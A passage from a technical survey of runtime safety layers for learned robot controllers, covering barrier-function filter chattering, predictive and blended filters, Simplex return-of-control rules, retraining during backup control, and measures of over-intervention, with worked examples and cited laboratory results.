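is positive. At rest, the drone may sink to a height of about 0.25 metres. The policy pushes it down with 5% of its weight, which is an acceleration of −0.49 m/s². The commanded acceleration a affects the rate of change of h only through the term −8wa, which vanishes when the drone is at rest. The table shows what the filter does at a height of 0.27 metres with α = 1.

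| Speed of descent | Lowest acceleration the filter allows | Acceleration the drone receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | +0.28 m/s² | +0.28 m/s² |
| 0.05 m/s | +0.20 m/s² | +0.20 m/s² |
| 0.02 m/s | +0.03 m/s² | +0.03 m/s² |
| 0.01 m/s | −0.24 m/s² | −0.24 m/s² |
| 0.005 m/s | −0.78 m/s² | −0.49 m/s² |
| 0 m/s | No limit | −0.49 m/s² |

A filter that recalculated continuously would let the drone settle gently toward the edge of the safe set. If the filter recalculates only ten times a second, a drone at rest receives the policy's full push for a tenth of a second. By then the drone is sinking at about 0.05 m/s, and the filter commands an upward acceleration of about 0.2 m/s². When the drone has nearly stopped, the filter no longer limits the policy, and the push returns. If the drone is close enough to the edge, one of these pushes carries it out of the safe set.

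Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a Crazyflie 2.1 drone in the laboratory and reported it in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. The filter's command swung rapidly between a downward push of 14% of the drone's weight and an upward push of 37%, and the drone left the safe set.

The policy never commanded more than 5% downward, so the filter must have added to the downward push. The formula for h suggests why. Below the edge, the filter has to raise h. If the drone is already rising slowly, reducing its speed raises h, so the filter can push down on a drone that is already too low.

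Faster sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a related simulation with a thousand decisions a second, the policy's command was a constant −0.1, while the filtered command ranged from −3.20 to 2.04.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) shows that the problem is common. If the command always acts in the same direction in the state space, as it does for many machines, and a single smooth function h encloses a bounded safe set, then the filter is inactive in at least one state at every level of h. This is because the gradient of h turns through every direction around a closed level curve of h, so at some point it is perpendicular to the direction in which the command acts. On the drone's ellipse, this happens at the lowest and highest positions at which the drone can rest.

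The claim that filters eliminate chatter therefore holds for a filter that recalculates continuously and whose commands always have a real effect on h. Actual filters recalculate at intervals, and in many ordinary designs the commands sometimes have no real effect on h.

### Keeping the filter active

In the 2024 paper, Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies on the same drone.

| Remedy | Result in flight | What it gives up |
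|---|---|---|
| Pull the command toward a backup's command as ∇h·g approaches zero | The drone stayed in the safe set. The command still chattered, but only between −0.16% and +2% of the drone's weight | The backup has to lead the machine away from the inactive states, or it stays in charge for good |
| Rotate the ellipse by 30 degrees, so that the policy is harmless where the filter is inactive | No chattering and no violations | The rotated h may not be a valid barrier function, so engineers have to verify it again |
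| Replace the ellipse with five straight edges, none of them parallel to the direction in which the command acts | No chattering. The drone briefly left the new set but never the original one | A large part of the original safe set |

The first remedy needs almost no extra computation. It also suits machines with many state variables, for which finding all the inactive states in advance may be impractical. In this flight, the filter switched near the inactive states to a backup that made the drone hover. This greatly reduced the chattering but didn't end it.

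The 2025 paper by Brunke and colleagues uses two barrier functions. The safe set is the lens-shaped overlap of two large ellipses, one limiting the drone's descent speed and the other its climb speed. Each ellipse has inactive states, but they lie at vertical speeds of 2.5 m/s, and the drone never exceeds about 0.7 m/s inside the lens. At least one of the two conditions therefore limits the command everywhere in the safe set.

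They also derive how often the filter has to recalculate. Let F be the fastest rate at which the state can change, and let L measure how strongly that rate depends on the state. Between two decisions Δt apart, the state can drift by at most (F/L)(e^(LΔt) − 1). If the safety margin tolerates a drift of e_max, the filter is safe when

Δt ≤ (1/L)·ln(1 + L·e_max/F).

The tolerable drift e_max shrinks as the filtered command becomes more sensitive to the state. With a single ellipse, chattering made the command so sensitive that no margin could satisfy the condition. With two ellipses, a tiny margin satisfied it, but only because the simulated filter made 10,000 decisions a second. At 100 decisions a second, the guarantee no longer held, although the simulated machine behaved much the same.

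On a real quadcopter in the laboratory, with 60 decisions a second, the single-ellipse filter oscillated and let the drone leave the safe set, whereas the drone stayed inside with the two-ellipse filter and the same policy. This is good evidence for the barrier design, but it provides little evidence about a guarantee that needed thousands of decisions a second in simulation.

Engineers have to do extra design work to find barrier functions that cover each other's inactive states and whose conditions never conflict. For a general nonlinear machine, the researchers suggest checking this at a large number of sampled states, which is weaker than a proof.

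### Looking further ahead

Predictive filters, which plan a whole sequence of commands, chatter for a different reason. The standard version checks the whole plan for safety but minimizes only its change to the policy's next command. It therefore lets the policy reach the boundary before making a large correction, and the cycle repeats when the policy heads for the boundary again.

In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) changed the filter to simulate the policy over the next several steps and minimize a weighted sum of the predicted corrections. Each step counts 15% less than the one before. The filter can then make a small correction now to avoid a large one later. The safety constraints don't change, so the filter keeps its original guarantee.

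They tested the filter on a Crazyflie 2.0 drone in the laboratory. The controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres of the center and below 0.5 m/s. They flew the drone five times with each filter, and the table gives the averages. Roughness is the overall size of the changes in the command, and the last column gives the number of steps at which the filter changed the command by at least 10%.

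| Filter | Roughness of the command | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – |
| Standard, one step | 30.26 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on changes in the command | 15.86 | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.21 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.69 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 194 |

With the ten-step filter, the average swing near the boundary fell from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, and the largest correction fell by about a third. But the filter intervened in 39% of steps instead of 15%, because it started earlier. Comparing the two filters by intervention rate alone would therefore favour the one that makes the drone swing more.

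Penalizing changes in the command, a common way to smooth motion, also reduced the chattering. However, the penalty applies everywhere, not just near the boundary. In a simulation with a fast but safe path, it pulled the machine well off the path, while the ten-step filter did not change the commands.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also point out that chattering can undermine the safety guarantee itself. The guarantee depends on a model fitted to recorded motion, which may not include such rapid changes of command. If it doesn't, the model's error can exceed the limit the filter allows for.

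The real drone used a conventional linear controller. The researchers tested learned policies only in simulation, on a cart that balances a pole. They tried three controllers in that simulation, two of them learned, and the new filter reduced roughness by up to 73%. Looking ten steps ahead took about 60% more computing time than looking one step ahead. The filter also has to run the policy on predicted states, so it cannot work with a human pilot and is difficult to use with a policy that steers from camera images.

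### Smoothing the command

Passing the filter's output through a smoother removes sudden changes, but is dangerous if the safety condition doesn't account for the smoothing. The robot from the braking example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s if its brakes immediately provide a deceleration of 5 m/s². If a smoother with a time constant of 0.3 seconds builds up the braking gradually, the robot needs about 12.8 metres. A filter designed for instant braking would therefore start to brake about 2.8 metres too late.

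*The Space-Time Transform* reports an extreme case from simulation in which smoothing outside the safety condition eliminated chattering, but no run was safe and the machine crossed the boundary by 176 metres on average. The filter could no longer control the machine because the command it could adjust was no longer part of the condition. Putting memory inside the barrier function instead made every run safe and reduced chattering by more than 99%.

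Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems*, take a similar approach. The machine receives a smoothed command s, which follows the filter's raw command r according to

ṡ = (r − s)/τ,

where τ is here the smoother's time constant. The method treats s as part of the machine's state, as if it were another speed or position. The barrier condition then covers the delay, and the filter starts to act early enough to allow for it. Further barrier conditions keep s within the motors' limits. The computer still solves only one quadratic program in each control period.

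In simulation, a wheeled vehicle drove around a circular obstacle to a target. The new method kept it safe and gave the smoothest commands of the three methods tested. A conventional filter with a penalty on changes in the command gave hardly smoother commands than one without, and from one starting direction its quadratic program had no solution.

Smoothing slows the response, and a larger τ slows it further, so the machine has to keep more distance in reserve. Liu and colleagues add that the extra settings are hard to tune. Their guarantee also assumes that some command always satisfies all the conditions at once, which is harder to ensure with more conditions. They haven't yet tested the method on a real machine.

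### Blending the policy with the backup

Simplex designs can avoid the jump at the switch by mixing the two controllers' commands. The racing-drone filter in Singletary's thesis did this with a fixed rule. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, let the machine learn how sharply to change the mixture. The group includes Lui Sha, who introduced the Simplex architecture. The machine carries out

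a = (1 − λ)a_policy + λa_backup,

where λ is the backup's share. If m is the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 in clearly safe states to 0 at the boundary, then

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The backup's share is 0 when m = 1 and 100% when m = 0. The sharpness p, which training sets between 1 and 25, controls how the share changes between these points. Halfway to the boundary, the share is 38% with p = 1 but only 0.7% with p = 10, so a high p makes the change almost as abrupt as a switch. If the monitor predicts an immediate violation, it sets λ to 1 at once, so an abrupt takeover remains possible as a last resort.

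Blending is mainly meant to help the policy learn while the safety layer is running. Under a hard switch, every unsafe command leads to the same backup action, so the training data don't show which commands were worse. In one simulated test, the policy had to balance a pole on a cart 0.1 or 0.2 metres away from the position that the backup pushed the cart toward. With a hard switch, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and learning stalled, whereas with blending the policy kept improving and relied on the backup less and less.

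The blended controller broke no safety rules in four simulated tasks. On a quadcopter task, it earned an average return of 741, while a Simplex switch earned 17.5 and averaged 50 violations. Its advantage was less clear on the other tasks. The difference on a walking robot was smaller than the variation between training runs, and the switch did slightly better at controlling blood sugar. Avoiding violations also depended on intervening early enough. When triggered as late as possible, the blended controller averaged one violation on each of the quadcopter and walking robot tasks.

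Cao and colleagues then trained a policy on a real cart and pole in the laboratory, using a small embedded computer that sent 50 commands a second. Over three runs, the machine operated safely while its performance improved and the backup's share of control fell. They didn't report a measure of chattering for these runs, so the hardware test supports the claim of safe learning better than the claim of smoother motion.

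Blending lets the backup influence commands before the machine reaches the boundary of the safe set, so the policy no longer has full authority inside it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model or an overly cautious backup can limit performance. Mixing two good commands can also produce a bad one. If a robot is heading straight for a pillar and the policy steers left while the backup steers right, an equal mixture drives it into the pillar. The formula for λ approximates the safety margin as changing linearly between the two commands, and this approximation fails when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

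## Giving control back to the learned policy

A Simplex system also needs a way to return control from the backup to the complex controller. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the first Simplex systems disabled the complex controller after an unrecoverable command until someone re-enabled it by hand. This suited engineers testing new control software, since a controller that had just failed probably needed repair anyway.

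Switching permanently to the backup suits a long mission less well. A patrol drone that needs its backup about once an hour would do an hour of useful work, then spend the rest of the day flying slowly or sitting on the ground. Handing control back also makes the backup easier to design. Phan and colleagues point out that a backup that soon returns control doesn't have to be good at the mission, so engineers can concentrate on safety.

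### Latched and unlatched layers

Hobbs and colleagues divide safety layers into unlatched ones, which give control back as soon as the triggering condition clears, and latched ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses an unlatched rule, in which the policy acts whenever the monitor classifies the state as recoverable and the backup acts otherwise.

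Latched layers use several release conditions:

| Release condition | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The delivery robot's backup drives for 12.45 seconds | The clock runs whether or not the machine has recovered |
| Target state | The pendulum's network resumes when the instability index falls below 0.1 | The backup may never reach the target |
| Clear predicted path | Auto GCAS ends its pull-up once the aircraft will clear the terrain | The prediction may be wrong |
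| System reset | An operator supervises a restart of the computer | The machine needs a safe place to wait |
| Human decision | The rover stays stopped until a person acknowledges the stop | Somebody has to be available and understand what went wrong |

Designers can combine these conditions. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the backup steers toward a recorded safe trajectory. The policy resumes either when the robot is close to that trajectory and a minimum time has passed, or when a maximum time is reached. The maximum prevents the backup from keeping control forever, but it also returns control to the policy even if the robot hasn't recovered, so the monitor must be able to switch back to the backup immediately.

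### Why the return rule has to be stricter

In the earlier Simplex example, the backup stopped the rover 59 centimetres from the wall and kept control. Suppose instead that the policy always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the layer is unlatched, so the policy resumes as soon as its next command would pass the forward check.

While the backup controller brakes, the spare distance stays at 58.6 centimetres. At lower speeds, one period of acceleration uses less of that distance, so the monitor eventually accepts the policy's command again.

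| Speed when the policy regains control | Spare distance before its command | Spare distance after its command |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 m/s | 58.6 cm | 5.4 cm |
| 0 m/s | 5.4 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 0 m/s | 4.0 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 0 m/s | 2.6 cm | 1.2 cm |

Each time the policy regains control, it keeps it for one period, then the monitor blocks its next command and the backup stops the rover. The forward rule works correctly throughout, and the rover never touches the wall. But the rover ends up 1.2 centimetres from the wall instead of 59, so a distance reading that was 2 centimetres too long would have caused a collision.

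The rule for returning control to the policy therefore has to be stricter than the negation of the rule for switching to the backup. As in hysteresis, the machine should have enough room for the policy to keep control for a while, not just enough for its next command to be recoverable.

### The two Neural Simplex rules

Phan and colleagues propose two stricter rules. Let FSC(s, a) be true when command a in state s triggers a forward switch, let π be the policy, and let f be the model that predicts the next state.

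The first rule simulates the policy from the current state s₀, with sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(sₖ)), and returns control if

FSC(sₖ, π(sₖ)) is false for every k from 0 to T.

For the rover at rest 59 centimetres from the wall, the simulated policy accelerates for six periods and triggers a forward switch on the seventh. With T = 10, the monitor does not return control. If the policy were about to reverse away from the wall, the same rule would return control immediately. The rule is therefore less cautious than one that considers every possible command, but it requires the model to be accurate for the whole simulation and the computer to run the network at every simulated step.

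The second rule returns control if the current state s is farther than ε from every state in which the policy would trigger a forward switch:

inf{d(s, s′) : FSC(s′, π(s′)) is true} > ε.

Here d measures the distance between two states, and inf (the infimum) gives the smallest such distance. Phan and colleagues instead print sup (the supremum), which gives the largest, and repeat this in the conference version. Suppose the nearest triggering state is 0.1 metres away, the farthest is 5 metres away, and ε is 0.4 metres. The infimum keeps the backup in control, while the supremum returns control to the learned policy only 0.1 metres from a triggering state. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the accompanying text and the formula for their simulated rover both describe the rule correctly.

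That rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At top speed, the forward switch occurs if the next command would bring the nearest sensor reading below 0.41 metres. This threshold allows 0.2 metres for the required clearance, 0.2 for braking and 0.01 for the blind spots between sensors. The return rule adds the distance the rover can cover in five control periods, 0.4 metres, so the policy resumes at a reading of 0.81 metres. The policy can then run for at least four periods before another forward switch is possible.

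A backup that only braked would never satisfy this rule, because it would stop the rover at a reading of about 0.21 metres. The rover's backup therefore brakes to a stop, picks a random safe heading, turns and drives away. It repeats this sequence if it meets another obstacle before the policy resumes.

When the safe set is an ellipsoid, the distance rule becomes a single comparison. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the backup's safe set is the region where xᵀPx ≤ c, and the policy resumes where xᵀPx ≤ rc, with r below 1. The inner ellipsoid is √r times as wide as the outer one. Nesti and colleagues used r = 0.1 for their pendulum, so the policy resumed only when the pendulum's state was within about a third of the distance from the balanced position to the edge of the safe set.

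### SOTER

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) built a way to return control from the backup to the main controller into a programming framework for robots. Its monitor runs every Δ seconds and hands control to the backup if any controller, however bad, could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. It checks two periods ahead so that the backup is sure to run at least once before the drone can leave the set.

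Control returns when the drone enters a smaller region, φ_safer, which has to meet two conditions:

- From anywhere in φ_safer, no controller can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup brings the drone into φ_safer in finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ, so that the monitor is sure to notice.

The first condition protects the drone when control returns to the learned policy. The safety proof doesn't use the second condition, which protects only the mission.

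Designers can make φ_safer smaller than the first condition requires, which leaves a gap between the two switching boundaries. For obstacle avoidance, Desai and colleagues left no gap. They chose the largest φ_safer allowed, which contains exactly the states in which the forward rule doesn't fire. The policy was therefore guaranteed only one period of control before the next takeover. For the battery, they left a very wide gap. The backup lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a landing, and the mission resumes only when the charge is above 85%.

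The SOTER paper describes tests on a patrol drone with known, stationary obstacles and no wind. The main untrusted controller was the drone's stock autopilot, although the paper also experimented with one built from data. On one course, apparently in simulation, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 24 with the backup alone and 14 with SOTER. Switching back therefore preserved about 70% of the time the untrusted controller saved over the backup.

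A longer simulation covered 104 hours and about 1,505 kilometres. Desai and colleagues count 109 takeovers that avoided a potential failure, and the untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer didn't run the backup's program in time. The safety proof assumes that the backup runs on schedule, so these crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, could prevent such crashes.

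They also flew SOTER on a real drone, a 3DR Iris, but did not report how many takeovers or crashes occurred on those flights. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that ran only in simulation.

### A return rule from a barrier certificate

The SOTER monitor needs the set of all states that the machine could reach, which can take a lot of computation to find. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a test that takes less computation, based on a barrier certificate. This is a function h, much like a control barrier function, that proves that one particular controller is safe, in this case the backup.

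For the forward switch, the monitor predicts h one control period ahead from its current value and rates of change. It subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if any state variable could pass its limit within that period.

The policy resumes when

h ≥ mη|ḣ|,

where η is the length of a control period and m is a whole number greater than 1. At its present rate of change, h would then take at least m periods to reach zero. Each state variable must also be at least m periods away from its limit, whatever command the machine receives.

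Damare and colleagues tested the design with a neural network that regulates the voltage of a solar power unit. They ran it on a real-time power-grid simulator with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds. In the simplest of three grid layouts, an attack algorithm searched 100,000 starting states and found eight in which small changes to the network's inputs led to a voltage violation. The backup prevented all eight violations, and the network regained control every time. On average, the backup stayed in control for 7 periods with m = 2, 11 with m = 3 and 16 with m = 4.

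### When the return rule affects safety

Phan and colleagues state that the choice of return rule "does not affect safety", and Damare and colleagues give the same reason for using a rule of thumb. They argue that the forward switch will catch any dangerous command, so a poorly chosen return rule can only cause extra switching. This is correct if the monitor checks every command the policy issues and the backup always takes over in time, but neither condition is guaranteed.

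In both papers, the monitor applies the forward rule only if the policy was in control in the previous period. In the period when control returns to the policy, the monitor applies only the return rule, so nothing else checks the policy's first command. Phan and colleagues therefore require that no command can trigger a forward switch in a state where the return rule holds. The printed rule with the supremum doesn't meet this requirement.

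The rule of Damare and colleagues may not meet this requirement either. At the moment the backup stops h from falling, ḣ is zero, so the first part of the rule holds however small h is. If the state variables are also far enough from their own limits, the policy resumes, and its first command could push h below zero. Their simulations showed no such failure, and a monitor can avoid this problem by applying both rules before it returns control.

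In the SOTER crashes, the backup controller took over too late. If the 34 crashes were in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, 24% of takeovers failed. Each time control returns to the policy, another takeover may become necessary. Even if each takeover has only a 1% chance of failing, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over 5 takeovers and 39% over 50. A return rule that prevents needless switching therefore makes the machine safer as well as smoother.

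If the backup can keep the machine safe for as long as it holds control, the monitor can wait for several good readings before it returns control to the learned policy, since a late return only loses time. The monitor must switch to the backup on the first bad reading, because any delay uses up stopping distance.

A single setting for the minimum time between switches breaks this rule, because it delays switches to the backup controller as well as switches back to the policy. Suppose the rover is at rest 59 centimetres from the wall, the policy regains control, and the software forbids another switch for one second. The rover hits the wall at 1.5 m/s after about 0.8 seconds, while the software is still blocking the switch to the backup controller.

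### The moment of return

Even a return at a safe moment can go badly if the policy's first command is very different from the backup's last one. *Bumpless transfer* is the practice of matching the two commands so that the machine doesn't jolt.

The problem is easiest to see in a conventional speed controller, which learned policies often rely on to carry out their targets. Such a controller typically commands the acceleration

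u = K_p·e + K_i·z,

where e is the target speed minus the actual speed, z is the integral of e (its running total over time), and K_p and K_i are constants. The integral helps the controller overcome steady disturbances such as a slope.

Suppose the target is 10 m/s and the backup holds the vehicle at 6 m/s for 5 seconds. If the idle controller keeps adding up the error, z grows by 4 × 5 = 20 metres. With K_p = 0.5 per second and K_i = 0.1 per second squared, its first command is 2 + 2 = 4 m/s², half of it from an error that the backup caused on purpose. Engineers call this integrator windup. The remedy is to reset the integral at the moment of return to

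z = (u_backup − K_p·e)/K_i.

The backup was holding a steady speed, so its last command was zero, and z therefore becomes −20 metres. The new controller's first command is then also zero, and its acceleration builds up gradually.

A neural network usually has no integral to reset, but the software can phase in its commands over about half a second. The monitor then has to check the blended command that the motors will receive. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists sudden transitions among the main problems of the Simplex architecture and replaces the switch with a weighted mixture of both controllers. The blending method of Cao and colleagues also has no single moment when control returns to the learned policy. On their cart and pole, the backup's share rose mainly when the safety margin fell below about 0.3.

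A jump in the target can matter as much as a jump in the command. *SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for controlling a car's speed, changes the target speed when it switches controllers. This can put the car outside the new controller's safe region even though the car's speed hasn't changed, so the design needs longer dwell times.

Some networks also carry a memory of recent measurements from one step to the next. If the software freezes this memory while the backup is in control, the policy resumes with outdated information about its surroundings. Running the network in the background keeps its memory current, but its inputs then reflect commands it didn't issue, a situation that may never have occurred in training. Clearing the memory avoids both problems, although the network needs a few steps to rebuild it. Any of these methods can work if the designer tests the policy starting with the memory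 it will have when it resumes.

The backup can also store information from when it was last in control. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, use a backup that estimates disturbances and stores whether it was turning toward the goal or driving to it. The estimate isn't updated while the policy drives, so their safety conditions have to hold for every value the estimate could have and for both stored modes.

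The backup may also leave the machine in a state that was absent from the policy's training. A policy trained on fast laps may never have had to start from rest with the car's nose against a barrier, particularly if every training run ended at the first dangerous command. Returning control near a trajectory that was safe in the past, as in the 2025 work on human feedback, reduces this risk. Testing the policy from the states where the backup usually finishes would reveal the problem before deployment.

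Finally, the policy may repeat its mistake as soon as it regains control. The random heading in Neural Simplex makes this less likely. Shivakumar and colleagues instead change the task by having the backup skip to the next destination when a simulated robot's plan would take it outside its permitted area. The remaining option is to change the policy.

### Retraining during the backup's turn

Phan and colleagues retrain the network while the backup drives. In each control period:

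1. The network proposes a command, which the machine doesn't carry out. This is called shadow running.
2. A simulation predicts what the command would have done in the next period.
3. The training program scores the result, with a large penalty if the command would have triggered a forward switch.
4. It adds the result to a pool of examples and updates the network.

The simulated rover started from 10,000 random positions. A forward switch occurred in 456 runs. The backup was in control for 70,974 periods in total, and each period produced one update. In later tests, successive versions of the network controlled the rover without a backup, each from the same 1,000 starting positions. A run ended if the network gave a command that would have triggered a forward switch.

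| Runs out of 1,000 | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Would have triggered a switch | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover met, helped more than another 3 million samples of ordinary training. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new course.

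Phan and colleagues say that the monitor can return control with high confidence that the network won't repeat its mistakes. Their rover results don't support this for a single takeover. The backup was in control for an average of 156 periods in each affected run, and even 20,000 updates reduced the failures only from 100 to 79, an improvement that came from hundreds of takeovers combined.

Retraining can work faster when the mistakes are few and specific. Damare and colleagues retrained their voltage network on the states that the attack algorithm had found. After retraining, the network still failed from some of those states with m = 2, but from none with m = 3 or 4. A higher m makes the return rule stricter, so the backup kept control for longer and the network got more training. In the simplest layout, the network trained for 56 periods in total with m = 2, 88 with m = 3 and 128 with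 m = 4. They also found that learning from the backup's own commands worked about as well as shadow running and didn't require a simulation.

As a policy improves, it may make sense to leave it in control for longer, which a fixed return rule doesn't allow. *UniIntervene++* (2026) therefore learns when to take over, how to correct the robot and when to hand back control, and keeps updating all three as the policy learns. But a learned return rule is unverified, so the system still needs a separate forward check to offer a guarantee.

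### Making sure the mission advances

A machine can switch between the policy and the backup forever without reaching its goal, even if every return to the policy is safe. Heydari Shahna and colleagues address this by requiring the backup to undo the effect of the policy's error before it returns control. They use a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The policy keeps control as long as each of its actions reduces V by at least a set amount. The monitor detects a bad action only after it has happened, by which time V may have risen by up to D.

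If V equals B when the backup takes over, the backup must reduce it to B − R or less, where R is greater than D. It must also stay in charge for a minimum time and bring the robot into a region from which the policy can safely resume. The next bad action can raise V by at most D, so the next takeover happens at a value no higher than

B − (R − D).

Each cycle therefore makes progress. If V starts at 100, with D = 3 and R = 5, each takeover begins with V at least 2 lower than at the one before, so there can be only about 50 cycles. A dwell time alone doesn't guarantee this, because V may not fall during that time.

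In 20 simulations, the robot reached its goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it. In the other two, the monitor stopped the run under its own safety rule. Heydari Shahna and colleagues then ran 24 field trials with a 6,000-kilogram robot on asphalt and soft ground. The policy was a lookup table trained by reinforcement learning, not a neural network. The backup took over eight times, and control returned to the policy each time. The researchers don't present these trials as proof that the real robot meets the theorem's conditions, which include exact knowledge of its state.

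Other return rules have also run on real machines, while some of the best-described ones have not:

| Return rule | Most realistic test |
|---|---|
| Predicted path is clear (Auto GCAS) | Daily operation, with human pilots |
| Error repaid and minimum time passed (Heydari Shahna and colleagues) | Field trials, with eight returns |
| Drone is in φ_safer (Desai and colleagues) | Real drone, with no published counts |
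| State is inside a smaller ellipsoid (Nesti and colleagues) | Laboratory pendulum |
| 25 safe periods in a row (the small racing car) | Laboratory car |
| Fixed dwell time of 12.45 seconds (Jäger and colleagues) | Simulation for all measured results |
| No forward switch in T simulated steps (Phan and colleagues) | Simulation |
| Farther than ε from the switching boundary (Phan and colleagues) | Simulation |
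| h ≥ mη\|ḣ\| (Damare and colleagues) | Real-time simulation |

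## Interventions that cancel the policy's benefit

A safety layer can return control to the policy promptly and still take it too often. It over-intervenes when it overrides harmless commands or changes dangerous ones more than safety requires. The machine stays safe but loses some of the speed or skill that its designers trained the policy for.

### Measuring over-intervention

The measures that Hobbs and colleagues suggest for comparing trigger settings also show how invasive a layer is.

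| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time under the backup | The share of time that the backup is in control, or that a filter changes the command |
| Size of the change | The difference between the policy's command and the actual one, at one moment or added up over a run |
| Distance from the boundary | The value of h, or the spare distance, when the layer acts |
| Size of the safe set | Its volume as a share of the largest safe set that any controller could achieve |

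Ranking filters by how long they act can give a different result from ranking them by how much they change the acceleration in total. Suppose one filter acts for 5 seconds of a 100-second run and changes the acceleration by 7 m/s², while another acts for 50 seconds and changes it by 0.2 m/s². The second filter is ten times as invasive by time, but the first is 3.5 times as invasive by total change, which is the change in acceleration multiplied by the time it lasts (35 m/s against 10 m/s).

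A high intervention rate may also mean only that danger was always present. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes a filter for a system that shares control between a pilot and automatic assistance. In four fault scenarios, the filter was active 67–100% of the time. Tracking error was 8–77% larger without the filter than with the pilot alone, but stayed within 14% of the pilot-only level when the filter was used.

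The size of a filter's correction can also be misleading. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on a simulated robot hand that had to move a rubber duck from one pose to the next without dropping it. The table gives the average correction as a percentage of the largest possible command.

| Filter | Average correction | Goals reached | Drops |
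|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Residual: adds a learned correction to each command | 15.3% | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Barrier: finds the nearest command that a learned condition allows (mildest setting shown) | 10.8% | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Switch: uses a fallback controller when it predicts a drop | 16.5% | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The residual filter corrects every command a little, so it would rank as the most invasive of the three by number of interventions, but it reduced the share of goals reached by less than one percentage point. The switch changed the commands by about the same amount on average and reduced that share by almost 13 points. The only reliable way to measure the loss is to run the policy on the same tasks with and without the layer.

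### Why average performance slides toward the backup's

Suppose a policy drives a robot at 2 m/s and its backup drives it at 0.5 m/s. If the backup is in control for a share r of the time, the average speed is

(1 − r) × 2 + r × 0.5.

| Backup's share of the time | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed in m/s | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

By this formula, the delivery robot on its square course drove as if the backup had been in control 99% of the time. The share must be measured in time rather than distance, because if the backup covers half the distance, it is in control for 80% of the time and the average speed is only 0.8 m/s.

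This average can understate the loss because it assumes that the policy performs at its best as soon as it regains control. If the backup takes over for 2 seconds in every 10, the formula gives 1.7 m/s. But if the robot then needs 3 seconds to accelerate back to 2 m/s, it travels 2.25 metres less in each cycle, and the average falls to about 1.5 m/s. The loss is larger if the monitor tends to intervene where the policy has its biggest advantage, such as in fast corners.

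Interventions can do much more harm in tasks that either succeed or fail. If each intervention has a 10% chance of leaving the policy in a situation from which it can't finish the task, five interventions reduce the success rate by 41%, even if each lasts only a few tenths of a second and the intervention rate looks negligible.

### A safe set that is too small

One cause of over-intervention is a safe set that leaves out many recoverable states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a machine whose position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, and whose acceleration is limited to the same range. They find a safe set in the shape of an ellipse:

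1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v² ≤ 1.

The ellipse has an area of about 2.7, while the largest possible safe set has an area of about 3.7. A layer that keeps the machine inside the ellipse therefore rules out about a quarter of the states in which the machine could still avoid a violation.

The gap can grow quickly with the number of state variables. The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 52% of it in three dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve, the number of state variables in a standard drone model. These shares don't measure how often the backup controller intervenes, because a machine may rarely enter the corners outside the ball. But some of those corners contain states with high speed and little remaining room, which a policy trained for speed is likely to reach.

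### Assuming the worst about other people

Even an exact safe set can be restrictive if it has to allow for everything a nearby person might do. Suppose a robot arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, its sensor readings arrive 0.1 seconds late, and a person's hand can move at up to 2 m/s. The hand could travel 0.6 metres before the arm stops, so the arm has to stop whenever a hand is within 0.6 metres of the space it needs for stopping, even though most hands at that distance are resting on the table.

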